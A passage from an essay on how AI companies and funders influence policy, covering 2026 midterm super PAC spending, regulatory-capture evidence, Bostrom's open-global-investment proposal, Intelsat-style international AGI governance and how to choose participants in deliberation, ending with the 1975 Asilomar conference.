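One form of agenda-setting is the argument that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. One interviewee described a subtler form, in which the companies' focus on text and image generation drew attention away from police and military uses of AI.

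The study counts a policy as regulatory capture if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy met that test, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that big companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

The counts measure how many interviewees considered a mechanism important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting could come up in 15 interviews and still have less effect than one well-placed amendment. The interviewees could describe lobbyists at work but could not observe what Congress would have done without the lobbying. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies harmed the public. The paper uses interviews because most evidence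 of influence is private, and it warns against concluding that capture has already happened.

Donations have become much more important since then. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The centre, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, says the industry's earlier gifts to President Trump's inauguration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. But Trump had already promised to repeal his predecessor's order on AI, so the donors would probably have got some of what they wanted without giving.

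### Predictions that steer money and policy

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) also develops the idea of agenda-setting in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that predictions about human-level AI attract investment because nobody can check them yet. A promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date can last for decades, whereas an ordinary sales pitch fails when the product disappoints. Each new investment makes the promise look more credible, and regulators then appear to be obstructing something inevitable. The paper calls this "deep hype".

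The paper relies on statements by AI leaders and investors. It does not measure how much investors would have invested, or what officials would have done, if the leaders had kept quiet. Accurate predictions can also influence investment. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the work. By that estimate, someone who invested in 2025 based on a forecast of that kind would have been well informed.

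Warnings, like promises, can influence policy. Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development is based on a forecast of what AI agents might do within six to twelve months. Because the forecast has a date, people can soon begin to judge it.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a blog by its Strategic Futures team about how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) says that some serious risks require collective action, but that it should be "as narrow and modest as possible". That principle would suit a company facing regulation. The post also says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, which suits OpenAI less, and it describes its views as the author's own. Ball worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, so officials may take the team's ideas more seriously than those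 on an ordinary company blog.

An analyst estimating the influence of a company's forecast would have to ask who else was predicting the same thing. If independent researchers had reached the same conclusion and officials were already listening to them, the company's forecast added little.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first American general election in which rival AI groups spent large sums on congressional races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the main groups and their results.

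| Group | Aim | Main funders | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, with one federal law overriding state laws | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for the most advanced models | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Four named Democrats won; one of five named Republicans won |
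| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making AI-industry money a liability for candidates | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All 11 campaigns against candidates succeeded |

Gage puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups wanting stronger rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats, using another tracker. Both totals leave out Elon Musk's general support for Republicans, which The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026) estimates at six times the larger figure. Musk runs an AI company but had many other reasons to want a Republican Congress, so it would be a mistake to count all of his spending as AI money or to assume that none of it was.

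Some of the money is hard to trace. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025 and finished with just over $20 million, yet the whole industry side recorded only $27.9 million in spending on candidates. Running costs and state campaigns may account for some of the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Anthropic's $40 million is also hard to count as campaign money, because the company gave millions to the nonprofit on condition that none of it go to elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).

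The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

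### Why a win rate does not measure influence

A group can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If it supports 80 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 20 who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 88 of the 100 to win even if its money changes nothing.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and a model for the AI groups, advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

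A low win rate can be just as misleading. If a group raises ten candidates' chances of winning from 20% to 35%, most of them will probably still lose, but the group has had more effect than one that backs a hundred safe incumbents.

Candidates' party also affected the groups' records in 2026, when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats did far better than its Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, where the two big networks took opposite sides, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Party explains these results better than AI policy does.

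The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together has the same weakness. Their 11 successes involved ten candidates, because both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A swing towards the Democrats cannot explain his defeat, which makes it the most interesting of the ten, but one race is not enough to show what effect the money had.

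In the primaries, the two big networks put most of their money into races whose outcome was in doubt, much of it into the Bores contest alone. They were far more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so that election was a weak test of the money's influence. The industry's largest spending on such a race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but the amount is uncertain. Gage finds $3.2 million in federal records, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million and press reports give $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

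Voters may not have known that the campaign ads they saw had anything to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter who responded to either ad was not endorsing the funder's views on AI.

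Winning a seat is also only one step towards changing a law. Suppose a group raises a candidate's chance of winning by 4 percentage points, and that the candidate has an 80% chance of supporting the group's bill, compared with 30% for the opponent. The group gains 0.04 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.02, expected votes for its bill. It would need 50 such races to gain one vote on average, in a House of 435 members.

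Making legislators fear a group may cost it less than winning elections. If a group's reputation makes each of 100 legislators 2 percentage points more likely to support a bill, the group gains two expected votes without having to win a race. White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress rests largely on such fear, and that its losses have weakened it. The AI industry's money may even have begun to hurt the candidates who receive it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

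Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but it is less clear how much AI affected the congressional races. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though larger shares said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most votes but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. If so, the election changed AI policy a great deal, for reasons that had little to do with the AI groups' spending.

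### Comparing requests with results

Researchers can estimate influence more directly by comparing what each side asked for with what the government did. They can do this for American regulations because of a process called notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and then issues a final rule. Researchers record whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule is stricter or looser than the proposal, then check whose requests the changes match.

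In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but the study found no similar tendency for other commenters.

This is better evidence than a set of interviews, because it includes the outcome and compares business with everyone else. It still does not show why the agencies changed their positions. Businesses may have threatened to sue or pointed out real mistakes. The rules also predate general-purpose AI, and agencies may be less willing to accommodate business on a subject that voters are watching closely.

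This comparison can misstate companies' influence, as an invented example shows. An agency proposes that AI companies report serious accidents within 3 days. The companies ask for 30 days, safety groups ask for 1, and the final rule allows 15. The companies seem to have gained 12 days. But if the agency's staff thought 3 days was impractical and would have settled on 10 anyway, the companies gained only 5. If the agency first planned to propose 1 day and changed its mind after talking to the companies, they gained more than 12. Companies can also ask for 30 days when they would be happy with 15, so the difference between what they request and what they get doesn't reliably show how much they lost.

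For AI, such comparisons often have to use plans and voluntary frameworks because the United States has few binding federal rules for general-purpose models. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted material. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules and did not mention copyright. The plan partly met OpenAI's first request, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced it, because the administration had opposed AI regulation from its first week.

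The comparison becomes more informative when a government acts against its earlier position, when companies disagree, or when one company wants something nobody else would have asked for. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a case of the last kind. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Even in that case, an analyst would have to account for European governments' own wish to protect local companies.

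### Separating information from capture

Officials need some of the information lobbyists give them. A regulator who has never seen how a company tests its models may write an expensive rule that does nothing for safety. Wei and colleagues consider industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason. The business comments in the Yackees' sample may have improved some of the rules.

Funders also disagree with one another. Andreessen and Horowitz paid for a campaign against Bores while Anthropic-backed groups paid for one supporting him, and much of their influence may have cancelled out. Disagreement matters in lobbying too. One interviewee thought the appearance of industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, and legislators who hear OpenAI's investors contradict Anthropic have a reason to look into the question themselves.

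But rival funders can still share interests that the public does not, and a debate between them can leave other groups out. Neither of the big networks represented the voters who rejected data centres. Gage also finds that people concerned mainly with AI ethics had some influence on policy but no money in the election.

Several signs help to tell useful information from capture, though none is conclusive:

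- Someone without a financial interest can check the claim. If only the company has the data, officials can ask for access or for an independent test.
- The company reports bad results as well as good ones.
- It takes the same position in public and in private. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that supported regulation publicly were much less supportive behind closed doors.
- People outside the industry take part before officials write the first draft, when the main choices are still open.
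- The rule treats similar companies alike. An exemption that fits a single company needs a reason that would persuade its competitors.
- Officials can explain the decision with evidence that would still hold up if the company's own figures turned out to be wrong.

The same testimony can be both informative and self-interested. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former government officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed helpful expertise with points that suited the exchange. Dismissing them as lobbyists would have meant losing the expertise, but a committee with its own technical staff could have used it and checked the rest.

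## Deciding how much say funders should have

Estimating how much influence a funder has does not settle whether it should have that influence. People who argue about this usually hold one of four views: funders should steer the companies they own, everyone affected should have a say, elected governments should decide, or funders should settle commercial questions and public bodies should settle the rest.

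### Four views of who should decide

The case for giving funders a say is that they bear financial risk. Shareholders get what is left after the company pays its staff, suppliers and lenders, so they gain from good decisions, lose from bad ones, and have a reason to choose carefully. Many also invested on the understanding that they could steer the company, and investors who expected to lose that right would ask for better terms or invest elsewhere.

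But shareholders can lose only what they put in. For example, an imaginary company worth $1 trillion might consider a release with a 90% chance of gaining it $200 billion and a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage to other people. Paying for the damage would bankrupt the company, so shareholders would lose $1 trillion and the victims would bear the other $4 trillion. On average, the release is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000, or $80 billion, to the shareholders. Shareholders who calculated carefully would therefore vote for it, even though, counting everyone, it is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 5,000, or minus $320 billion.

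Defenders of ownership reply that funders would steer only within the law, and that the law can make companies insure against harms they could not pay for. Insurers would then charge heavily for dangerous releases or refuse to cover them. Insurance works only up to the amount that insurers can pay, which is far below $5 trillion. Legislators would also have to set the required cover, so government would still make the largest decisions.

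The argument for giving everyone affected a say starts from consent. People who might die in an AI accident have more at stake than any investor, and nobody has asked their permission. But advanced AI might affect everyone alive, and if each person could refuse, nothing could be approved, including medical uses that would save some of their lives. People could instead have a say without a veto, through citizens' panels that speak for populations too large to consult. Someone would still have to write the panel's question, and people not yet born could not sit on it.

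Elected governments can bind every company at once, so they can order a slowdown that no company dares to begin alone. Voters can also remove them. But each government answers only to its own voters, while the leading American companies' decisions affect people everywhere. Other governments can regulate what those companies sell locally. This protects their citizens from a bad product, but not from a runaway AI agent or an engineered virus that starts abroad.

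Dividing decisions between funders and public bodies is attractive because they know different things. An investor probably knows more than a legislator about what to charge for a chatbot and less about whether the police should use it. But many decisions are both commercial and public. Releasing a model before its safety tests finish brings in revenue sooner but also exposes the public to risk. If the company could label that release "commercial", it could keep public bodies out of the decision. The best answer is to sort decisions by their consequences instead of their subject, and to have someone other than the company sort them.

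### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out a detailed proposal that relies heavily on ownership. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that companies should develop it under five conditions:

1. People and governments all over the world can buy shares. Even rival powers may invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
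2. The host government makes it hard for itself to seize the company. It could promise not to nationalise it or tax it punitively, and the company could spread its data centres across several countries.
3. The company governs itself more strictly than an ordinary large corporation. Its board might meet more often and have its own resources for oversight.
4. The government sets rules for responsible development, or enters a partnership with the company. It can ban unsafe products and halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards.
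5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

The model allows for one leading company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them. If there is only one, governments might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust law.

He thinks wide shareholding is more inclusive than it sounds. A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere, whereas anyone with savings and access to a broker could buy shares in a listed company. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He puts it at about 0.96 for the national project, even if all Americans had equal stakes, and at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

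The comparison is more accurate for profits than for control, because voting power isn't proportional to share ownership at Anthropic or Meta. Americans would also have a say in a national project without having to pay for it.

His argument that the model is practical is stronger. The model uses existing company law, needs no new treaty or vast public budget, and gives today's companies and investors less reason to fight it. Powerful people who owned shares would oppose a government that tried to seize the company, and rival countries that shared in the profits might race a little less hard.

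Bostrom also trusts American property law more than American treaties. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it, but Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. He points out that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war to continue full cooperation on atomic energy afterward, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. He admits that property rights have also failed, as when the government froze foreigners' assets in national security crises.

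He compares his model with three others.

- A Manhattan-style project, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, would put one government in charge. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, the company and its host government can each stop a dangerous project. He also worries about secrecy, since Harry Truman learned of the original project only after he became president.
- CERN is the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together. An AI version would be fairer to other countries and perhaps more acceptable to rival powers. But governments would take years to set it up, and it would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world.
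- Intelsat was an international consortium that built a satellite network, and its members voted roughly in proportion to what they invested. Bostrom considers it the closest of the three to his own model. He prefers private shares because governments would not have to find the money, but he concedes that an official collaboration might seem more legitimate and might spare other countries from paying American tax on their profits.

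None of these models, including his own, would stop a rival country from building its own AI.

### What a voice would cost

At a valuation of $1 trillion, 1% of a company costs $10 billion. The largest sovereign funds, asset managers and technology companies could pay that, as could a few very rich people. A country with an annual output of $10 billion would have to spend all of it. Someone who invested $10,000 would own one part in 100 million, and a million such investors would have to vote together to match a 1% stake. Bostrom's 20% limit on any one country would restrict only those with at least $200 billion to spend.

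Early investors paid much less. The computer scientist Wei Dai, in a comment on Bostrom's paper, recalled turning down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. A 1% stake cost $10 million then and would have cost $1.7 billion at the $170 billion valuation Anthropic was seeking in August 2025.

Even a $10 billion investment may give an investor little say in a company. To illustrate how a company could separate votes from profits, Bostrom describes three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 0.1% of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 50.03% of the votes. At a $1 trillion valuation, founders with $1 billion of shares would outvote the holders of the other $999 billion. He says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but nothing in the market forces a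 company to do this.

Bostrom answers by comparing shareholding with the alternatives. People in poor countries would have very little influence as shareholders, but they might have even less over an American government project or a privately held company. Charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares on their behalf. This is a fair reply to someone who wants nationalisation, but it doesn't do much to answer the view that everyone affected should have a say, because the charities would still need billions of dollars to have any real influence.

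### Criticisms and caveats

Dai's own objection was that the proposal would reward founders and early investors for making human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that they had acted under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He was open to higher taxes on enormous fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, provided they fell well short of confiscation. Such taxes would recover some of the money but would not reduce the founders' voting power.

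Another reader pointed out that insiders can use a company for their own ends, for example by building an AI that favours them over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that government officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. The 2026 listings suggest that companies may be worse in one way, since Class A shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, while voters can remove a president.

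Some readers thought he was describing the present and calling it a plan. He partly agrees. He presents the status quo as an imperfect version of his model, and says one use of the model is to argue against changes that would make things worse, such as nationalisation. He rejects the charge that he would let companies do as they like, because the host government could stop them. The proposal's safety therefore depends on the government's willingness to use its power. His defence also conflicts with the second condition, under which the government gives up its most drastic remedy, taking over the company.

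One reader refused to accept even a 1% risk of human extinction on other people's behalf. Bostrom responded that AI that does what people want might greatly lengthen their lives, so stopping it would mean giving up that chance. He added that the paper compares ways of developing AGI and doesn't cover whether anyone should. He holds the proposal tentatively and means it only for the period before AI far exceeds human abilities.

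### How Intelsat tied votes to investment

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two motives. American officials wanted a quick success in the space race, and they feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. Comsat was a private company, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each owned half the shares and had six directors.

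Comsat and its foreign partners founded Intelsat two years later. The founding treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), estimated the cost at $200 million. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost and held the same percentage of the satellites and the votes. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat, the largest investor, also managed the system.

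In practice, most decisions were unanimous. When members could not agree, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so Comsat could decide them alone and had all the power on the Banzhaf index. For fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets and large contracts, it needed another 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so Comsat needed some European support. But after 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for certain budgets, contracts and launches, which let Comsat and those three countries outvote all of Europe.

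New members reduced existing members' shares proportionally, but the treaty capped the newcomers' combined share at 17%. Comsat's share could therefore fall from 61% to no lower than about 50.6%. The other countries accepted this because the arrangement was temporary. They expected the American lead in technology to shrink and their own bargaining position to improve before the permanent agreement.

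Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that the main issue in those later talks was how to internationalise a body that had been "very much a creature of the United States". The permanent INTELSAT agreement, which governments negotiated until 1971 and which took effect in 1973, divided authority among three bodies:

- Governments met in an assembly with one vote each. They could amend the treaty, but on general policy they could mostly only make recommendations.
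- The investors, which were mostly state telephone companies, also had one vote each when they met as a group. They set general rules on prices and access.
- A board of governors ran the business, with votes that depended on how much each investor used the system. No governor could cast more than 40%, and the others shared any excess equally.

The board could pass a major decision with two-thirds of the votes, provided they came from at least four governors. It could also pass one if all but three governors agreed, regardless of how many votes those in favor held. An investor at the 40% limit could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors to join it to block a decision under the second rule. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

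This history supports funder control less than the voting rules suggest. Members got votes according to how much they used the system, so those with the most say were also those that a bad satellite would hurt most. *Telecommunications*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, also notes that three American agencies had the job of instructing Comsat. An elected government could therefore direct Comsat's votes, even though private shareholders carried the financial risk of the American stake.

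### How Intelsat became a private company

Intelsat had little competition at first. By the 1980s, private companies could afford their own satellites, and in 1984 President Reagan declared competition to be in the national interest. Hecker (2005), in *Telecommunications*, told Congress that the new companies objected to Intelsat's tax exemptions and its immunity from lawsuits. In many countries, the telephone company that part-owned Intelsat also decided which competitors could enter the market. Intelsat's managers disliked having to make business decisions through an intergovernmental body.

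Congress pushed Intelsat to privatise. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) proposed to keep Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised, and to make Comsat follow government instructions when voting on privatisation. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its business to a company in Bermuda, whose shares went to the old investors in proportion to their stakes. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005.

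Governments kept a small supervisory body, ITSO, to protect the public purposes of the old organisation. ITSO's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), as members amended it for the privatisation, requires ITSO to ensure that Intelsat covers the whole world, keeps serving countries that depend on it and treats customers fairly. ITSO had its own money for twelve years and then had to negotiate its funding with Intelsat. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complains that Intelsat chose an arbitrary amount, well below what the agreement required. That is one side of a dispute, but a supervisor is clearly vulnerable when it depends on the company it supervises for funding, so public bodies that supervise AI companies would need money that the companies cannot withhold.

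### Adapting Intelsat to AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this precedent. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. It would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the work, and leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres.

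| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, from 1973 | Forethought's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61%, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board | 52% |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all but three governors | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition | AI companies under contract |
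| Private funders | Comsat cast the US votes | Comsat cast the US votes | May own shares but not vote |

The other founders would own 15%, and countries that stopped training advanced models would share 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Google or Amazon could therefore profit from the project, but they would have no vote on what it built or released.

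The voting rule needs more work. If private buyers took the whole 23% and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds test alone. The only check on it in major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

Intelsat showed that a country with a large technological lead may choose to share control. But the United States had strong reasons to share in the 1960s, because it wanted to impress developing countries and needed ground stations abroad. Forethought identifies several ways in which AI differs from satellites. AI's military uses are more important, which makes sharing harder. Governments developed much of the satellite technology, and the American government controlled the rockets, whereas private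 companies lead in AI. The United States also depends more on its allies now, especially for the machines that make advanced chips, which gives the allies more bargaining power but could slow negotiations.

Advanced AI also costs far more than Intelsat did. Intelsat's original $200 million in 1964 would be about $2 billion today, and Anthropic raised roughly 60 times that much in its November 2026 share sales alone. Governments that wanted to replace the private funders would have to provide money on that scale.

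The temporary agreement may be the hardest part to copy. Intelsat's smaller members could wait for better terms because they expected to catch up. If AI speeds up its own development, the leading country's advantage might grow instead, and that country would have little reason to honour a promise to renegotiate. A satellite network that turned out badly could also be replaced, which may not be true of an AI system that has escaped its developers' control.

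Forethought's note tentatively ranks the international project it proposes slightly above well-regulated private development, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one place.

### Would diversified owners be more careful?

Both Bostrom's proposal and the ordinary stock market would give many votes to pension funds and index funds, which buy small stakes in nearly every large company. Some people argue that these funds should have more say than other investors because they also own shares in the companies that an AI accident would damage.

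Suppose an early release would add $50 billion to an AI company's value but cost other listed companies $200 billion through cyberattacks. An investor that owns 5% of the AI company and nothing else would gain $2.5 billion. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company would gain the same $2.5 billion but lose $10 billion elsewhere, so it should vote against the release. The fund also has less reason to want AI companies to race each other. If it owns equal shares of two competitors, it gains nothing when one takes customers from the other, and it may lose if both skip precautions to win.

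The argument covers only harms that reduce the value of the portfolio. If AI let companies replace workers and keep $200 billion a year that they used to pay in wages, a diversified fund would profit, but many of its savers would lose more in wages than they gained in their pensions. The fund's accounts would also not include a death in a country with no stock market, or the loss of a freedom that has no price. And a fund that owns every competitor might favor a slowdown for a bad reason, because less competition lets those companies charge more.

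Fund managers may not act on the argument even where it is right. A manager with a 0.05% annual fee would earn only $3.75 million a year from saving its clients the $7.5 billion in the example. Rival funds would benefit from the better decision without paying for the research behind it. An index fund also cannot easily threaten to sell, because it has promised to hold whatever is in the index.

Three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, according to a 2017 study that Bostrom cites. He compares them to elected representatives, because savers choose who acts for them. But most savers probably choose a fund for its fees and returns, not for its manager's views on AI. The comparison would be closer if funds let savers direct their share of the votes, a practice known as pass-through voting.

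Diversified owners are useful participants when something that benefits an AI company could harm another company. For example, they are better placed than an investor in a single company to object to lax cybersecurity. But they have no special claim to speak for workers or people who own no shares, and at founder-controlled companies the founders can outvote them.

### Sorting the agenda

The four views conflict less over particular decisions than they do in general. Few people think a parliament should set the price of a chatbot, or that shareholders alone should decide whether an AI system may fire a weapon. Someone preparing a discussion can sort decisions by asking who would suffer most of the harm if a decision were wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it.

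| | Reversible | Hard or impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Funders bear most of the cost** | The company decides and funders advise. *Example: the price of a subscription.* | Funders have a strong say, perhaps through a supermajority vote. *Example: a ten-year contract for chips.* |
| **Other people bear most of the cost** | The company decides within public rules, and a regulator can stop it. *Example: using a model to screen job applicants.* | A public body must approve first, and funders only give evidence. *Example: publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download.* |

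In the hypothetical release at the start, outsiders would bear four-fifths of the $5 trillion in damage, and much of it would be permanent. A public body should therefore decide whether the release goes ahead, even though it would be the company's most important commercial decision of the year. Funders could explain what a delay would cost them, but they would not have a vote on whether outsiders should bear the risk.

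The answers will often be uncertain. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. A ten-year chip contract can affect people other than the funders, because the data centre may raise its neighbours' electricity bills. Someone without a financial stake should classify each item, and where experts disagree about whether a serious harm could be reversed, it is safer to assume that it could not.

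The same test applies to delay. A 14-day wait does little harm and is easy to reverse. A pause of several years could keep patients from getting a treatment in time or make a country permanently lose its lead, so it could harm others as well as funders.

Companies can also make more of a decision reversible. A company might first give a model to 1,000 supervised testers for a month, with limits on what the model can do and a way to shut it off. A mistake would then do less damage, so the public body could leave more of the details to the company and its funders. The company would have to present the results and get approval before a full release.

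## Choosing who takes part in the discussion

After settling the agenda, an organiser has to decide who takes part. People usually take part because they have relevant knowledge, represent a group, have money at stake, were elected, or were drawn by lot.

| Basis for a seat | What it is good for | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Catching errors and judging what is feasible | Experts tend to invite people they know, and many of them work for the industry |
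| Organised interest, such as a union or trade association | Learning how a decision would affect a group, and winning its cooperation | People without an organisation have no delegate |
| Financial stake | Learning what funders would accept and what a delay would cost them | Harm to people who own nothing counts for little |
| Election | Authority to make binding rules, and a way to remove people who make bad ones | Officials think about donors, parties and the next election, and foreigners have no vote |
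| Random selection | Finding out what ordinary people think after studying a question | Some people decline, and the organiser controls what the rest read and hear |

The bias towards organised groups can be severe. Suppose a rule would earn one company $150 million and cost ten million people $20 each. The public would lose $200 million, more than the company would gain, but the company would send a team to a meeting about the rule, while hardly anyone else would travel to it over $20.

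Random selection avoids that problem but has two of its own. The first is that a small panel can leave out a minority entirely. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a panel of 15 people chosen purely by lot has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of including none of its members. Organisers can reduce this risk by drawing separately from each age group, region or level of education.

The bias that refusals can introduce is hard to correct. Suppose half the public worries about AI, and 12% of the people who worry accept an invitation but only 8% of everyone else does. People who worry will then make up 60% of the panel, even if it matches the population perfectly on age and education.

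An organiser can also use a different selection method for each role. For example, experts and funders can give evidence to a randomly selected panel, and elected officials can make the decision.

### Asilomar, 1975: scientists invite scientists

People still cite the Asilomar conference when a new technology causes alarm. It concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He phoned Berg to object, and Berg later dropped the experiment. Other researchers soon made the technique much easier. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause two kinds of experiments until they could meet to discuss the risks.

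More than 140 molecular biologists and geneticists from the United States and twelve other countries came to the meeting in California the following February, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg seems to have chosen most of them himself. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of such research, paid for the meeting.

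The Asilomar organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People. When one of them asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that he was not invited. Science for the People instead sent a document, which the organiser Sydney Brenner said most people "just read and threw away". But the group's absence was not entirely the organisers' doing. One member, Jonathan King, thought that sending a single left-wing delegate to a conference of 150 people would be a set-up.

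David Baltimore, another organiser, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. A working group had wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against building modified microbes for military purposes. The organisers left out the call for a treaty, and the delegates settled for a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

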